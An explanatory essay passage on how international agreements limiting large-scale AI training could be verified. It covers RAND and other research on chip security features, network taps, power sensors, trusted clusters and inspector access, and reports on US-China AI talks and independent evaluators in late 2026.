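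In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for checks that would satisfy both demands. Several of these researchers work at RAND, an American research organization. Their working paper draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed when they released it.

They consider only large-scale AI, which they define as work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. This keeps inspectors out of homes and small laboratories, but most of the checks would not reveal a small group running a dangerous model on a few machines, which is closer to the threat that worries Bostrom.

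### Four claims to check

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a government or company (the host, for short) declares its large groups of AI chips and what it has used them for. Inspectors then check four claims:

1. The host used its chips in the way it declared.
2. Those declared uses obey the rules.
3. The chips in declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The host has no large groups of chips that it has not declared.

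If all four are true, the host cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. Baker and colleagues adapted the list from one the IAEA uses, and it has the same division between declared and undeclared activity as the nuclear safeguards in Argentina and Brazil.

The checks are only about as good as the weakest of the four. If inspectors would catch violations of the four claims 90, 90, 80 and 40 per cent of the time, respectively, a careful violator would break the fourth and face a 40 per cent risk of being caught. Raising the first figure to 99 per cent would not change that risk.

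Even if inspectors could prove that a model's training stayed below an agreed number of operations, the model could still be dangerous. Chips and training methods also improve, so the same abilities require less equipment every year. Baker and colleagues therefore hope verification would give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build models with the same abilities. They don't expect it to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands forever.

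### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims.

| Layer | Who has to trust whom | What exists | What is still uncertain or unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the AI chips | Inspectors must trust the chips' designers and manufacturers | Nvidia, Huawei, Google and others have built or announced such features | Features that could withstand attack by a government, and complete records of a chip's work |
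| Taps on the network between chips | Both sides must trust a device that copies passing data | Designs that might fit existing chips | Suitable devices, and software to compare the data with the host's declaration |
| Sensors that measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals | Both sides must trust the sensors and the computers that analyse the readings | Ordinary power meters, and early methods for repeating parts of a training run | Good predictions of how much power a given task should use, and tamper-proof enclosures |
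| Whistleblower programmes | Staff must trust the inspectors to protect them; the host must trust staff to report only violations | Precedents in other fields | How many people would come forward |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors must judge whether staff can speak freely | Precedents in other inspections | How often interviews would expose a lie |
| National intelligence | Other countries must trust the agency's account | Working agencies | How outsiders could check secret evidence |

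The chips offer the most detailed evidence, because they handle the code and data directly. One feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties combine secrets for a single purpose. Both read a program in advance, then each supplies encrypted data that only this program can use on a particular chip. The chip runs the program and signs the result. For example, a host could supply its model and an inspector could supply a secret safety test, without either seeing the other's material.

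American and Chinese inspectors would each have trouble trusting this result from the other country's chips. The features have a poor record even among allies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

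Separate taps and sensors avoid some of these problems. They can be simple and secure without slowing the AI chips down, and some versions could be added to chips already in use. The last three layers, which rely on people, need the least preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", which seems fair for a power meter and a whistleblower but less convincing for undeclared data centres. One technical remedy is a chip that won't run without permission, but inspectors would first have to find the factories that make the chips, and perhaps the older chips that lack the lock. Baker and colleagues expect them to do this with satellite pictures and human sources. The layers therefore overlap most on the fourth claim, where they would need to be separate to catch a government with something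 to hide.

Chips that need permission also give a great deal of power to whoever grants it, since a country that could refuse permission could shut down another's AI industry. Baker and colleagues mention two safeguards. The rules could require several parties to approve any shutdown, or the host's own chips could grant permission while inspectors monitored them, so that inspectors would know about every permission but could not refuse any.

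### Sending people where the technology isn't ready

Governments might want an agreement long before better verification devices are finished. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for these devices.

Scher and Thiergart's clearest example is verifying where chips are. Future chips could prove their approximate location by replying to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel there and back. This requires a secret key inside the chip that nobody can extract, and today's chips are probably not secure enough. Inspectors could instead visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras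 to check that nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately.

Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Suppose a group serves 10,000 users, each receiving 50 short pieces of text a second at 4 bytes apiece. That takes 2 megabytes a second. If several groups were training one model with a trillion weights, they might have to exchange 2 terabytes after each step, which would take more than 11 days at that speed, and training takes many thousands of steps. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any of the host's code.

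Physical access is politically difficult to grant because it puts a rival's people inside a country's most valuable buildings. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq gives governments reason to worry about what else inspectors might be doing. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders are already frightened enough of AI to accept this. On that assumption, they think many agreements are "likely feasible", even if governments need them soon, but they also say that most of the methods they review require years of research. Checking that a data centre has not carried out a large training run is one of the tasks they consider difficult.

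### One claim, checked in two ways

Suppose a host says that a data centre with 10,000 chips trained no model above the agreed limit during the past 90 days. These figures are invented but realistic. The chips had 21.6 million chip-hours available (10,000 × 24 × 90). If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and the limit is 10²⁵ operations per model, training a model at the limit takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. The data centre therefore had enough capacity to train three models just above the limit.

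The host declares 15 million chip-hours for inference, 5 million for training one model and 1 million for maintenance. That leaves 0.6 million unexplained. Even if the host had used all of these to train the declared model, the training would have taken only 5.6 million, well below the limit.

Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work happened. They choose segments of the training and inference at random and repeat them on separate computers to see whether they get nearly the same results. If a tenth of the segments were false, 30 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one false segment (1 − 0.9³⁰). Inspectors then use power sensors to check whether the chips used about as much power as the declared work would require.

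As with the uranium at the Brazilian fuel factory, the conclusion depends on how accurate the measurements are. An error of 5 per cent in the total is 1.08 million chip-hours, which would raise the 5.6 million to about 6.7 million, still under the limit. An error of 10 per cent would raise it to about 7.8 million, which is over the limit, so inspectors could neither confirm the claim nor prove a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors faced with ambiguous results could ask for clarification, investigate one point more closely or demand a more intrusive check. After that they could call for a temporary pause or a partial penalty.

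The network taps provide separate evidence about the same claim. Chips training a large model together have to exchange updates constantly, and different kinds of work produce different traffic. The taps record random samples of this traffic, and software compares the samples with what the declared work should have produced. If the sensors and the taps both support the declaration, a mistake in estimating power use is unlikely to explain the agreement.

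Neither method covers data centres that the host has not declared. To find these, Baker et al. and Scher and Thiergart both propose tracking chips from the factory onwards. Few factories can make the chips, so inspectors would have fewer places to watch than if they searched a whole country for data centres.

### Keeping either side from controlling the result

Baker and colleagues propose dividing control at nearly every stage, because an inspecting country that controlled the taps could steal secrets and a host that controlled them could choose what inspectors saw.

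| Stage | What the host does | What the inspecting country does |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Examines a simple, published design | Examines the same design and uses it in its own data centres |
| Manufacture | Watches the assembly, scans the devices and takes a random few apart | Chooses a supplier it trusts and carries out similar tests |
| Recording | Accompanies the inspectors and keeps the devices off the internet | Seals the devices and later examines a random sample of the seals |
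| Analysis | Guards the outside of the computer room and limits what leaves it | Supplies, secures and operates the computers inside |

The computers in the last row form what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. It can take in a great deal of information but can output only a short answer. A model with a trillion weights of 2 bytes each contains 16 trillion bits. If the cluster gave one "yes" or "no" a day, which is one bit, it would need about 44 billion years to leak the model.

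The host still needs protection against an inspecting country that announces a false answer. One way would be to keep the recordings under two locks, one for each side, and have each side analyse them with its own software inside the guarded room. Both answers would become public at the same time. If they differed, a third country's experts could repeat the analysis from the same recordings. Neither side could then change the evidence or be the only one to interpret it. The host could still refuse to open its lock, so the agreement would have to treat refusal as a violation in itself.

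The devices in both layers might still come from the same factory, and the same trusted cluster might analyse both sets of data. Governments that remember how Crypto AG's customers relied on one secretly compromised supplier would want different manufacturers for the taps and the sensors. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", and building two for each pair of rivals would be harder still.

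### A central agency or mutual inspection

Baker and colleagues leave open which organization should do the checking. A popular suggestion is an "IAEA for AI", an international agency with its own inspectors. Countries would not have to admit a separate team from every rival, and small countries could learn about the largest AI projects without building their own inspectorates. The agency would also have the weaknesses of UNSCOM and the OPCW, because powerful members could lend it staff, withhold money or remove its director.

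Two rivals can also inspect each other directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missiles. Such rivals would have the motive and expertise to look carefully, as Argentina and Brazil do, but they might agree to overlook something that endangers other countries more than it endangers them.

An international AI agency could operate without being a single controller. The IAEA leaves punishment to governments, and an AI agency could share out the analysis as well. It might run a common set of sensors while the United States, China and a group of other countries each analysed the readings.

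The history of arms control offers some evidence about who gains power in these arrangements. At a 2026 hackathon on AI safety in the Global South, organized by Apart Research, a team examined 128 arms-control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database. It coded each on three dimensions:

- Access covers what inspectors may look at and where they may go.
- Recourse covers how a country can dispute the inspectors' conclusions.
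- Burden covers the reports and other duties that an agreement imposes.

Few of the agreements contained strong verification. States much more often chose to consult each other or make declarations. Agreements that gave inspectors more access also tended to demand more of the inspected parties, without giving them a matching right to object. Inspection and heavy obligations appeared mainly in two-party agreements, while multilateral ones offered more consultation and weaker powers to inspect.

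The team fears that an IAEA for AI would follow the multilateral pattern. Most members might get a seat and a complaints procedure, while the few countries with the most AI chips kept the power to inspect and to define a violation. The team compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which put the burden of inspection on countries without nuclear weapons. India rejected that treaty as discriminatory, built a bomb and gained status.

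These results deserve caution because they come from a quick hackathon project. One team member coded all the agreements, so nobody knows whether a second person would have scored them the same way. As the team points out, the coding records only whether a right exists on paper, not whether anyone could use it or whom it burdened. The contrast between two-party and multilateral agreements may also depend more on who the parties were than on how many there were. Two superpowers that already had thousands of warheads could demand more of each other than a large conference can demand of all its participants.

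The lack of a formal right of appeal may matter less between equally powerful countries. If China falsely accused an American laboratory, the United States could respond by restricting Chinese inspectors. A small country could not retaliate in this way. However, checks on large-scale AI would apply mostly to the countries with the largest data centres, so powerful countries would face a larger share of the inspections than they do under the nuclear treaty.

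Both groups of researchers note that verification becomes easier if export controls keep AI chips in a small number of countries. Fewer governments would then have to cooperate, but this might bring back the old inequality, because the others would be asked to accept permanent dependence in exchange for safety. They would have good reason to demand a role in the inspections, and perhaps guaranteed access to the models.

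### What governments and companies had done by late 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Later that month the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They match closely, except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says "AI".

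Neither quoted passage provides for inspections or defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of the channel. The channel could still be useful if AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online) broke into another country's infrastructure, because their government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. But the other government would have no independent way to check the explanation.

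People involved in China's negotiations told the commentator Yuyuan Tantian that the November talks should discuss a common scale of risks (华尔街见闻, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). They also wanted rules on which incidents a government must report, how soon, and what happens if it doesn't. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent spoke of exchanging good practice for testing models before release and of a direct channel for serious incidents.

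After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. An inspector would also find the agreement hard to verify, since the same weapon might wait for a human order one day and act without one the next. The two governments had scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November.

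None of this was close to an agreement with inspections. Trump had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Washington therefore had more reason to track where the chips were, but mainly to keep them from China.

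In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to having independent evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the sponsors of a bipartisan draft in Congress as converging on outside verification, because companies cannot be trusted to "grade [their] own homework".

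If a company chooses and pays its evaluators and can end their contracts, they have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors whom factories hired in the Gujarat trial. Assigning evaluators from a pool and paying them from a common fund would help. The Chinese government would still have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by Americans, so an international agreement would need some from other countries.

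Government institutes have gone further and run actual tests, though on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, that used confidential computing for safety tests. The pilot showed that a government body and a company could carry out such a test without revealing their secrets to each other. However, Anthropic took part voluntarily, and nobody had to convince a rival state that the chips could be trusted. The UK also belongs to an international network of these institutes, which governments formed in 2024 without China.
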